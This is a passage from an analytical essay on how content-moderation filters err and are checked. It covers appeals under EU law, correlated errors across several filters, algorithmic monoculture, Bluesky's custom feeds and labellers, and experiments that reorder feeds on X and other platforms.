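- Rights holders have to supply the relevant and necessary information before a platform becomes responsible for keeping a work out.
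- Users must have a complaint procedure with human review, and access to an out-of-court remedy and the courts.

The Court treated the complaint procedure as an additional protection for cases where the other safeguards fail. A platform therefore can't defend a filter that blocks parodies indiscriminately by pointing out that their creators may appeal. In the earlier example of the film lecture, the platform has no duty to block the video before anyone complains if it would have to make its own legal assessment to decide whether the lecturer may use her clips.

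This requirement applies to the filter itself, so it is more ambitious than the DSA's system of outside appeals. But the judges did not say how many lawful uploads a filter may block before it becomes inadequate. To enforce the standard, someone would have to measure the filter's false blocks, and a low number of complaints can't replace that measurement.

Germany has turned the principle into a rule that software can apply. Under its copyright law, platforms must presume that certain short extracts are lawful and leave them up while a complaint is pending. The limits include 15 seconds of film or music and 160 characters of text. The upload must also use less than half of the work, combine it with other material and earn no more than an insignificant income. The limits are crude, since a 14-second clip can infringe copyright and a one-minute clip can be a fair quotation. But the rule changes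 the decision for every upload of that kind, including those whose uploaders would never have appealed.

### Looking for a change in the filter

Eder and colleagues say that platforms can use rulings to adjust thresholds, clarify rules and retrain moderators, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. Appeals Centre Europe gives none either, although it describes how Meta restored one photograph after a ruling and how TikTok reported carrying out another ruling, on a suspended account. An operator might have retrained its filter without announcing it, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that nothing has changed. But the public evidence so far is much stronger that appeals correct individual decisions than that they correct filters.

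The best-known example of an appeal changing a filter comes from the Oversight Board, which can recommend changes to Meta's software as well as rule on posts. After the Board criticised the automatic removal of a breast cancer awareness post from Instagram, Meta said it had improved how its software recognised such posts. So a ruling can improve the filter, at least when it includes a specific technical recommendation and the company follows it. Dispute bodies that decide thousands of cases individually don't usually make such recommendations.

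In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that people who appealed on Facebook or Instagram could not explain why or supply evidence. Meta has now promised a text box and room for up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission has made this promise legally binding, and Meta has four months to comply. An explanation such as "this is a line from a television series" could help engineers as well as the person reviewing the appeal, but the promise does not require Meta to pass it on to the engineers.

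A platform could test whether the Slovak rulings improved its filter by drawing random samples of Slovak posts from before and after the rulings and having independent reviewers count the hate speech the filter missed and the lawful posts it blocked. It would do the same for a comparable language with no such rulings. If missed hate speech became rarer only in Slovak, and false blocks did not increase, the rulings would be a plausible cause. False blocks need to be counted because an operator could satisfy digiQ by lowering the filter's threshold and blocking far more lawful posts.

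Platforms already have to publish how many outside disputes they face, how those disputes end and what share of the rulings they carry out. They could carry out every ruling by restoring or removing individual posts, without changing the filter. The Commission is collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 for an evaluation of the DSA that covers dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). It could use the evaluation to ask platforms which rulings led them to change a rule, a model or a threshold, and how both kinds of error changed afterwards.

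## How several filters change the errors

An author who loses an appeal can still take her post to another service. If the filter there makes different mistakes, the post may appear even though nobody has corrected the first filter. But a scammer can try a second service too, so having several services with different filters can reduce the number of legitimate posts that are kept out everywhere while letting more scams through.

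### Three filters with independent errors

The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 2% of permitted items and missed 5% of forbidden ones. Suppose three filters with these error rates apply the same rules and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the others more likely to get the same item wrong.

If an item needs to pass only one of the three filters to be available somewhere, a permitted item disappears only when all three block it, which has a chance of 0.02³, or 0.0008%. A forbidden item stays out only when all three block it, which has a chance of 0.95³, or 85.7%, so 14.3% of forbidden items get through somewhere.

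| An item must pass | Similar real arrangement | Permitted items blocked | Forbidden items that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only filter | One dominant platform | 2% | 5% |
| Any one of three | Three separate platforms, open to any author | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | One operator that runs three models and follows the majority | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| All three | A chain, such as a search index, a chatbot's model and a safety check on its answer | 5.9% | 0.0125% |

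In the earlier example of a million items, the single filter blocked 19,800 permitted items and missed 500 forbidden ones. With three separate platforms, only eight permitted items would be blocked on all three, but 1,426 forbidden items would be available on at least one. The chain would let through about one forbidden item and block 58,220 permitted ones.

The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single filter, but it takes more computing, and one operator still writes the rules. The second row overstates how well separate platforms serve authors, because a post that survives only on the smallest platform has lost most of its readers.

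### When filters make the same mistakes

Real filters are unlikely to err independently. Suppose that half the time all three share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they err independently. The share of permitted items blocked everywhere is then

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02³ = 0.010004,

or about 1%. That is 9,904 items instead of eight. More filters would hardly help, since even a hundred of them would still share one outcome half the time and so block 1% everywhere.

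Filters have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would produce. The more errors they share, the more any arrangement behaves like a single filter. Correlated errors also make the majority vote less accurate. It now blocks 1.06% of permitted items and misses 2.9% of forbidden ones. The other two arrangements lose some of their benefits, but their drawbacks shrink too. Forbidden items available on at least one platform fall from 14.3% to 9.6%, and the chain blocks 3.9% of permitted items instead of 5.9%.

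Some evidence suggests that the assumption of "half the time" is reasonable. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative, recognise emotions in faces or understand spoken commands, with three services for each task and eleven datasets in all. On one set of about 62,800 texts, the services got 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2% wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 0.09% of the texts, but they failed together on 3.9%. Across the datasets, the rate at which all three failed was often about half the error rate of the best service.

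None of these services was moderating content. Some items may also be hard for everyone, though Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling a random selection of the faces that all three services had misread.

They also found that improving a service did little to fix the errors that all the services shared. When one service improved, items that both of the others had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10% of those it did correct. In one case, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors, none of them on an item that both of the others had got wrong. If filters behave the same way, an operator can report fewer false blocks every year without helping the people whom every filter blocks.

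### Why filters share errors

Developers often train their models on the same data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this in *Picking on the Same Person*. They use the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. To measure it, they divide the observed rate of these cases by the rate expected if the decision-makers' errors were independent. A ratio of 1 means that these cases are no more common than independent errors would produce. In the example above, where the three filters share half their outcomes, the ratio is about 1,250.

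One experiment used American census records to train models to predict, among other things, whether a person had a job or health insurance. Sometimes the models all learned from the same people's records, and sometimes each learned from different people in the same dataset. Sharing the records generally increased homogenisation but barely changed the models' error rates. Separate accuracy reports on several filters would therefore not show that the filters fail the same authors.

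Many developers also start from the same base model, a large general model that they adapt to their own task. In experiments, image models built on the same base shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. Text models shared more failures when the base was left unchanged than when it was retrained. Two filters built on one base model may therefore differ a good deal if their developers retrain it thoroughly. This evidence is indirect, because the models in these experiments performed different tasks, whereas competing filters may all enforce the same rule.

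A wrong entry in a shared blocklist, such as the secret database of alleged terrorist material, could lead several of the companies that use it to block the same journalist's footage. Publishers can also buy or borrow the same model. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the New York Times and Vox Media both used Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity and that handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. If Perspective misjudged a comment, both publishers would receive the same wrong score, even if they set different thresholds.

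Services from different companies can also have similar weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. On one set of short posts, all five wrongly flagged more than 40% of the acceptable ones. On another set, where the hatred was implicit, each missed at least a third of the hateful posts. These rates suggest that an author wrongly blocked by one service can't rely on another to accept the post, though they don't establish that the services failed on the same posts.

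### The author whom every filter blocks

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of the theory about this concerns hiring and lending, so applying that theory to information requires some care.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, which has the same mistakes. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two people hired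 would be better on average if neither firm used it.

Filters can create a similar conflict between what suits each operator and what suits everyone, although this theorem does not apply to them directly, because a candidate can take only one job while a post can appear on every platform. Suppose three platforms have independent filters that each block 4% of permitted items, and all three switch to one shared filter that blocks only 1%. Each platform now blocks fewer permitted items, but the share blocked on all three rises from 0.0064% to 1%, which no operator would notice from its own figures.

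Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why that rise matters morally. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral problem by itself, because an applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to the next. It becomes one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same silly reason can then exclude her everywhere. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) extends this argument to posts, and finds that decisions can be more arbitrary for posts about some social groups than others.

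The best reply to this worry comes from Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however the firms rank them. Monoculture changes who those ten are but not their number. Monoculture would exclude more people if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but Hedden and Raghavan consider that unrealistic because it would mean that using different algorithms created more jobs.

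For a filter that blocks posts, however, a fixed threshold is realistic, because a platform doesn't have a limited number of places and can publish every post that passes. The reply therefore fails for blocking, and the worry that some people will be shut out everywhere is stronger for posts than for jobs.

Ranking is more like hiring because the places are limited, but a web page can appear on the first screen of every search engine, while a candidate takes only one job. Three identical search engines with ten results each would show ten pages between them, while three different ones could show as many as thirty. Since people have limited time to read, some of the extra pages would gain readers at the expense of the original ten.

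Hedden and Raghavan take another objection to monoculture more seriously, and it applies to feeds as well as jobs. If the first few people who see a new author's posts happen to scroll past, a shared system may rate the posts as dull and stop showing them. Separate systems that learn from separate groups of users give her several chances. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, people chose between two options of unknown quality and always took the one with the better record. Over 1,000 choices, society identified the better option less often when everybody shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

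The harm to average quality may still be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that one kind of hiring market can lose when firms choose their own sources of advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. That result concerns the total value of the people hired, so it doesn't account for the harm to a person whom every firm rejects.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

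Many newer filters are built on large language models, so it matters whether models from rival companies make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

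| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. This weakens the case for competing filters, because operators want the most accurate models.

The three-filter calculation depends on the rate at which filters are wrong on the same item, which Toups and colleagues measured. The 60% is the wrong figure to use, because a filter that blocks or allows an item has only one possible wrong answer, so two filters that are both wrong always agree.

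Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a pool of 20, about 20% of applicants had no interview, though some of them were probably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected. In a related simulation, firms that all used the newest models hired the best people, even though those models resembled one another more than a random selection did, so greater accuracy can be worth some loss of variety, at least to the firms.

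### Authors look for the laxest filter

Authors can choose the platform most likely to accept their post, much as litigants go "forum shopping" for the court most likely to favour them. This helps scammers as much as it helps authors whose posts were wrongly blocked. If one of the three independent filters missed 20% of forbidden items instead of 5%, the share available on at least one platform would rise from 14.3% to 27.8%, and a scammer who knew which filter was weaker would post on that platform.

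Trying again works best when the filters are independent. In hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, an applicant who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if the firms all used the same model. A scammer with software can submit a message to 30 services more easily than most people can, so independent filters may help scammers more than the authors they are meant to help.

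Forum shopping requires the author to choose the filter. With middleware, readers choose it, and a scammer can't move them to a laxer one.

A single filter has the opposite weakness, since a trick that gets past it works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which people gain the most from gaming an assessment when it is the only one. Several filters protect against this if an item has to pass all or most of them, but not if passing one is enough.

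### Operators copy the strictest filter

Operators that face lawsuits have a reason to make their filters more alike. If one operator's filter catches a pirated film, the film's owner can argue in court that other operators should have caught it too. The safest policy is to block whatever the strictest competitor blocks. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) describes how copyright filters in the United States and the EU went from letting too much through to blocking too much, as platforms tried to avoid being sued. It doesn't show that operators copied one another, although avoiding lawsuits would have given them a reason to.

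This could cancel the benefit of having several filters. In the earlier table, the filter blocked 6% of permitted items at the low threshold and 2% at the middle one. If three platforms all adopted the low threshold and shared half their outcomes, about 3% of permitted items would be blocked everywhere. Authors would then be worse off than with a single platform using the middle threshold.

Both pressures could operate at once. Large platforms with a lot to lose in court might all become strict, while a small service beyond the courts' reach accepted whatever they rejected.

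### Disagreement as a guide for reviewers

Several filters can also help an auditor make better use of scarce reviewers, even if only one of them decides what people see. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that platforms' reported moderation staff, reviewing posts chosen by the best public models, would prevent only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, on average across six languages. An auditor with a much smaller staff has to choose carefully what to examine, and could start with the items on which the filters disagree.

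Suppose she can run two other filters on the operator's million items, and the three filters share half their outcomes, as before. The operator has blocked 29,300 items, of which 68% are permitted and so are false blocks. At least one of the other filters would allow 10,359 of the blocked items. If she reads items from this group, about 96% of them will be false blocks.

The method helps even more with missed items, which are too rare to find by reading at random. The other two filters would both block the same 420 of the items that the operator's filter let past. She could read all of them in a day, and 226 are forbidden.

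Filters disagree often enough for comparing them to be useful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. An auditor should compare decisions rather than raw scores, because operators can set different thresholds.

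Some disagreements are about the rule itself. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, the systems disagreed about sentences that call a group "great people" but use a slur to name it. Mistral's moderation service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the slur as harmful, while others seemed to judge the sentences by their friendly meaning. A reviewer can't settle this by rereading the sentence, because someone first has to decide whether the rule forbids the slur itself or only its use as an insult.

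The method misses every error that the filters share. In the example, 9,904 of the operator's 19,800 false blocks cause no disagreement. Choosing a different type of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models grade against written criteria, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

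It is also tempting to treat agreement as proof. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation. For these ten it gives about 3.5, and even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that the judges have in common.

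An auditor can test whether the filters' errors are independent by having people judge a random sample of the items that all three filters block. If the errors were independent, only eight of those blocks would be wrong among the million items. If the filters share half their outcomes, 9,904 of the 18,941 blocks are wrong, or 52%. A sample of 100 would be enough to tell these cases apart.

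## Competing filters in use

A competing filter helps authors and readers only if people use it. Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds and labels, is the largest test so far of whether they do. On other networks, researchers have changed the feeds of consenting users. These experiments show what a competing filter could achieve, but not how many people would choose one.

### Feeds and labels on Bluesky

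Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. It now has over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds, according to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026). Anyone can create a feed, and any user can pin it alongside Bluesky's own feeds, such as Discover.

Bluesky's app has no feature for building feeds, so most creators use a tool from another developer, such as SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator. To make a gardening feed, for example, a creator enters words, hashtags or emoji. The tool collects matching public posts, and Bluesky's app displays them to anyone who opens the feed.

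Most of these feeds gather posts on one subject, much as a hashtag does, and don't compete with Discover over how to judge a post. But some creators apply rules that other people would reject. The creator of one academic feed allows posts about Israel bombing hospitals because they are medically relevant, and accepts that this may offend some readers. Several art feeds ban AI-generated images.

Independent labelling services, which Bluesky calls labellers, work much as in the earlier example of the seal. Feed creators also use them to keep spam, misinformation or AI-generated images out of their feeds. A labeller's mistake can therefore remove a post from the feed of a reader who never chose that labeller.

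Building a labeller takes more skill than building a feed. One creator told Zhou and colleagues that no simple tool exists for building labellers, so the creator had to ask others for help with the code. The study did not count labellers or their subscribers, so its usage figures cover only feeds.

### Who builds the feeds

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, recruited mainly through posts on Bluesky in April and October 2025. In January 2026, they collected data on 88,302 feeds made by 41,955 people, or about one in 800 of the accounts they found.

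They divide creators into two kinds. Utility-providing creators want to deliver useful posts, and often leave a feed alone once it works. Community-building creators want a feed's readers to meet and talk, so they welcome newcomers and settle arguments. One of them compared the job to a librarian's.

Twenty of the 24 interviewees were community builders. But in 67.5% of all feeds, the creator had written none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed), so Zhou and colleagues concluded that most creators are utility providers. The interviews therefore mostly describe an unusually committed minority. People who made a feed quickly and then forgot about it were unlikely to volunteer.

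A typical post drew about 12 likes, reposts and replies in feeds where the creator also posted, and fewer than two in other feeds. The creators' work may have caused some of that difference, but creators are also more likely to keep posting in a feed that is already active.

### Upkeep, money and lapsed feeds

A keyword feed attracts spam as soon as people know its keywords. Sellers add the ten most popular hashtags to advertisements for unrelated goods, and feed creators respond by blocking accounts or excluding posts that combine those hashtags with typical sales language. Creators who use regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, sometimes don't fully understand their own filters, and one avoided changing the settings for that reason.

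Feed creators rarely hear from readers, because a feed has no built-in way to message its creator. Their tools show figures such as how often people open the feed, but not which posts a reader wanted and missed. A creator may therefore never find out that the feed wrongly blocked a post.

Promotion takes time too. One creator sent thousands of messages to people who posted about the same fandom, explaining feeds and how to set up an account. The creator said this worked but was "not a sustainable strategy".

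Almost nobody gets paid for creating feeds. Some ask for donations to cover the subscription for a tool. Graze lets creators sell advertising space, and one of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned $2,000 to $3,000 this way in a year, with advertisements making up about 2% of its posts. Its creator gave roughly half the money to projects that develop Bluesky's underlying technology. Other creators thought it wrong to profit from other people's art, or expected readers to copy a simple feed and offer it without advertisements.

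Feeds tend to lapse when they stop growing and their creators lose interest. The tools that host feeds could be a more serious weak point. One developer runs a free tool that hosts thousands of feeds, and for two years about 150 sponsors covered most of the server costs. A $1,000 grant from Bluesky lasted a couple of months. After the surge in users around the American elections, donations no longer covered the costs. If the developer gave up, thousands of feeds could stop at once, however well their creators maintained them.

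### How many people leave the default

Outsiders can't count the people who use custom feeds, because Bluesky's public data does not record who has pinned or opened one. Zhou and colleagues used likes for a feed as a substitute. Calculated from their figures, the feeds divide roughly as follows:

| Likes for the feed | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,200 | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | 37,800 | 43% |
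| 11 to 100 | 9,900 | 11% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.4% |
| Over 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, and all the feeds together had about 1.32 million. Many people presumably liked several feeds, so fewer than 4% of the 33.2 million accounts in the data had liked any.

That percentage could be far below actual use, because people can read a feed without liking it. One creator said that their feed had served a million people at once during major events. Even if that number is greatly exaggerated, counting likes misses many occasional readers. Many of the 33.2 million accounts also probably belong to people who no longer use Bluesky, so the share among regular users should be higher.

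The study's finding that 78.8% of feeds had no "active consumers" also sounds worse than it is. An active consumer is someone who liked both the feed and one of its recent posts. More than half of the 78.8% had no likes at all, so by definition they could not have had any. Among feeds with at least one like, about 38% had active consumers.

In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) counted over 39,000 feeds and concluded that their adoption was limited relative to the number of users, and that a few feeds got most of the attention. The number of feeds has more than doubled since then, but most still have hardly any followers.

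The low figures are partly due to a failure to tell people what they can choose. Seven of the creators interviewed wanted Bluesky to help people find feeds. One said that the app's "Feeds" tab still showed new users the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Many people may not know they have an alternative to Discover, so the figures don't prove that people prefer it.

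### One feed from a living room

While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. A developer known as Spacecowboy runs it from a living room. In April, Willison (2026) reported in *Serving the For You feed* that around 72,000 people used it and that it ran on a single gaming PC.

*Bluesky For You feed playground*, a web page for trying the feed out, lists the three steps of its logic:

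1. Find the posts that a user has liked.
2. Find other people who liked the same posts.
3. Show the user what else those people liked.

The page lets people enter an account, see the recommendations for it, and change settings such as how heavily the software demotes old or generally popular posts. Few large platforms let outsiders test a feed so easily.

Bluesky's For You feed weakens the objection that only a large company can afford to rank posts for each user. Ranking posts this way would be harder on X, because people post far more there and a competitor would need access to everyone's likes, which are public on Bluesky but not on X.

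Zhou and colleagues see the success of For You as a sign that even an open system ends up with the centralised, personalised feed it was meant to replace. This is partly fair, since For You also learns from behaviour to personalise its recommendations. But an outsider runs it and publishes how it works, and readers can drop it without leaving the network. It gives people who want personalisation a feed that Bluesky does not control.

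### Who holds the power

Bluesky still has several advantages over outside feed developers. In 2024, its own servers held 98.9% of users' data. It decides what new users see first, and its Discover feed can use clicks and views as well as public likes. It has recently begun to share some of this information with feed developers. One creator said this made "real recommendation work" possible, but a tool developer would have preferred that nobody collect the data. Building better rivals to Discover may therefore require giving more companies and hobbyists data about what people read.

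Power is also concentrated among the toolmakers. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that found SkyFeed hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024. Only three of the 24 creators they interviewed had built their own systems. The rest depended on what the tools could do, so a toolmaker that removed a feature or mishandled a language could affect thousands of feeds.

Feed creators have power over their readers too. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another said they could sell a feed to someone with a political agenda without anyone knowing. Readers can leave a feed that changes like this only if they notice, and most feeds have no public description of how they choose posts. Publishing the exact keywords would help spammers, so Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers samples of what a feed includes and leaves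 out.

### Changing X's feed without X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X during the 2024 American election campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published a revised version in November 2025. Researchers have usually needed a platform's help for such experiments, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that they rarely get it.

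The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans through two survey companies, and 1,256 people completed the study. Everyone installed the extension and agreed to have their feeds altered. It worked like this:

1. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed (unrelated to the one on Bluesky), the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and plain hostility to the other side.
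3. If a post expressed at least four of them, the software moved it down the feed. It deleted nothing, so someone who scrolled far enough would still find the post.
4. The participant saw the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds.

The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. After that, in one experiment with 727 people, it demoted hostile posts for about half the participants and left the others' feeds unchanged. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treated group's feeds.

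Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. But the effects in the two experiments were in opposite directions, as expected, which makes each result more credible. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while reading, though that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

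Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. The study is good evidence that an outsider can build a rival ranking for part of X that works as designed. University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) adds that the researchers have released the tool's code for others to use.

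The study shows much less about voluntary use. The researchers chose the filter, and participants did not know which version they had. People who most enjoy attacking the other party might never install the extension, and some might prefer the version that added hostile posts. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media on their phones. The University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) says it "may one day be possible" to let users control their algorithms, which is a reasonable summary of progress so far.

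### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition run from the University of California, Berkeley, tested several rival rankings for much longer. The organisers invited researchers to submit ranking software, and judges picked three winners. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared these and two rankings of their own with the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, using a browser extension that ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

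The five rankings made these changes:

- One moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up.
- Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

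The analysis covered 9,386 people, 2,729 of them in the control group. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The team's overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect.

Chance could account for some of this. The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankings had done nothing and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The finding on polarisation is more believable because the estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way and because it resembles the earlier result on X.

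Whether anyone would choose such a filter depends more on how it affects their experience. Overall, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also made people's experience worse. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation almost as much, without significantly worsening people's experience. If users could choose between the two, more would probably stay with the second.

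Time on the platforms barely changed. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. An operator worried about losing users' attention therefore has little reason to reject such changes outright.

The number of participants is a poor guide to demand when people are paid to take part. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking at about $50,000. Even so, only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, as the analysis required.

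Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and other prolific authors would have a reason to write more constructively. That is an argument for changing the main filter, because a politician who gains attention by insulting opponents has little reason to stop if only a few thousand people use a filter that demotes insults.

### Is user control an illusion?

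Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks reformers should stop relying on users to protect themselves. In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2024), he calls the campaign for middleware laudable but mostly speculative. He argues that it rests on a disproven theory that consumers can control their experience in today's online economy. Companies know far more about their users than users know about them. He wants enforceable limits on how companies design their services and collect data, and fears that middleware distracts reformers from pursuing those limits.

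He put this to Ethan Zuckerman at an event on middleware at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute (Tyler, 2026, *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*). Zuckerman cited the weekly screen-time reports on phones as evidence that people might manage their online lives more deliberately if given the chance. Sylvain answered that focusing on the user "doubles down on the problem we have now".

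Zuckerman conceded that middleware was a "partial, incomplete, imperfect solution", but also called it "a way of showing that another world is possible" that could help make the case for wider reform. Two other supporters, Daphne Keller and Richard Reisman, stressed that it could give users more control without inviting the government to intervene directly. They agreed that it would depend on whether platforms were willing, or legally required, to let outside software connect.

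Zuckerman and Brickman give a better answer to Sylvain in their written case for middleware, arguing that a platform-wide rule can help some users and hurt others. The same service may show one teenager posts that damage her body image and connect another with support for gay and transgender people that he can't find at home. A limit on screen time might help the first and isolate the second. Separate filters could treat them differently, which is hard to do with one design rule for everyone.

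Bluesky's experience supports Sylvain's points that few people seem to use the choice of feeds and that a new feed does not stop a platform from watching its users. But middleware is no longer speculative, since one person with a gaming PC can rank posts for 72,000 people. A law could also combine the two approaches by restricting what data every company may collect and requiring the largest ones to admit outside filters. Sylvain's warning about distraction would matter most if lawmakers treated a choice of feeds as a reason not to limit data collection.

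### Has a rival changed the main filter?

There is very little evidence that competition also helps people who never switch filters. Supporters hope it will, because an operator that loses users to a better filter should improve its own.

Zuckerman and Brickman offer one anecdote from their lab, which built Gobo, a tool that combines feeds from several networks. An early version explained why each post was in a user's feed, and within a month of its release, Facebook added a similar explanation. They think it very unlikely that Facebook copied them. They guess that people inside the company were already debating the idea and that seeing it in use swayed the debate. Even if they are right, explaining a filter is different from changing what it shows. They also give no evidence that users had been leaving Facebook's feed for Gobo.

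Twitter did the opposite and priced out Block Party's mass-blocking tool. Complaining to the company had not worked either. Zuckerman, a recovering alcoholic, had told Twitter that he could not block liquor advertisements. Its staff promised to look into adding a way to do so, but Twitter never introduced one.

A stronger case involves people moving between networks. Van Raemdonck (2024), in *Where Does Power Consolidate on Bluesky?*, describes millions of people leaving X for Bluesky within weeks in late 2024. That November, Meta's competing network, Threads, began to offer its own custom feeds, and Meta said it would show users more posts from accounts they followed and fewer from strangers. The timing suggests that Bluesky's growth influenced Meta. But Threads users were already complaining about posts from strangers, so Meta might have made the change anyway.

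A person who replaces only the filter puts less pressure on the operator than one who leaves the network. When someone on Bluesky switches from Discover to For You, she stays on Bluesky and her friends can still reach her, so the company loses little. An operator that depends on advertising has more to lose, but it can also block the rival filter's access.

No operator is publicly known to have changed how its own filter selects posts because users had switched to another filter on the same network. This may have happened without outsiders knowing, since companies rarely explain such changes. Bluesky could make this easier to check by publishing what share of their reading users do in each feed and a dated list of changes to Discover.

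## Who checks the filter's owner and the checkers?

Bluesky can publish or withhold those figures, and it can change Discover at any time. X can change how it scores Community Notes, and Meta what its software looks for. Any outside check has to deal with an operator that keeps these powers. The checkers also have employers, budgets and political views.

Four questions help in judging a body that checks a filter:

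| | Who appoints it? | Who pays it? | What can it compel? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the DSA | The platform | The platform | Access to data, and a written answer to its recommendations | The platform can decline its advice; the Commission can reach other findings |
| Oversight Board | Its members and trustees, after Meta chose the first chairs | Meta, through a trust | Meta's decision in a single case | Meta, on policy |
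| Community Notes | The company sets the conditions for joining | The company runs it; the human contributors are volunteers | A note under a post | The company, by changing the software |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Taxpayers and the largest platforms | Documents, changes and fines | The EU's courts |

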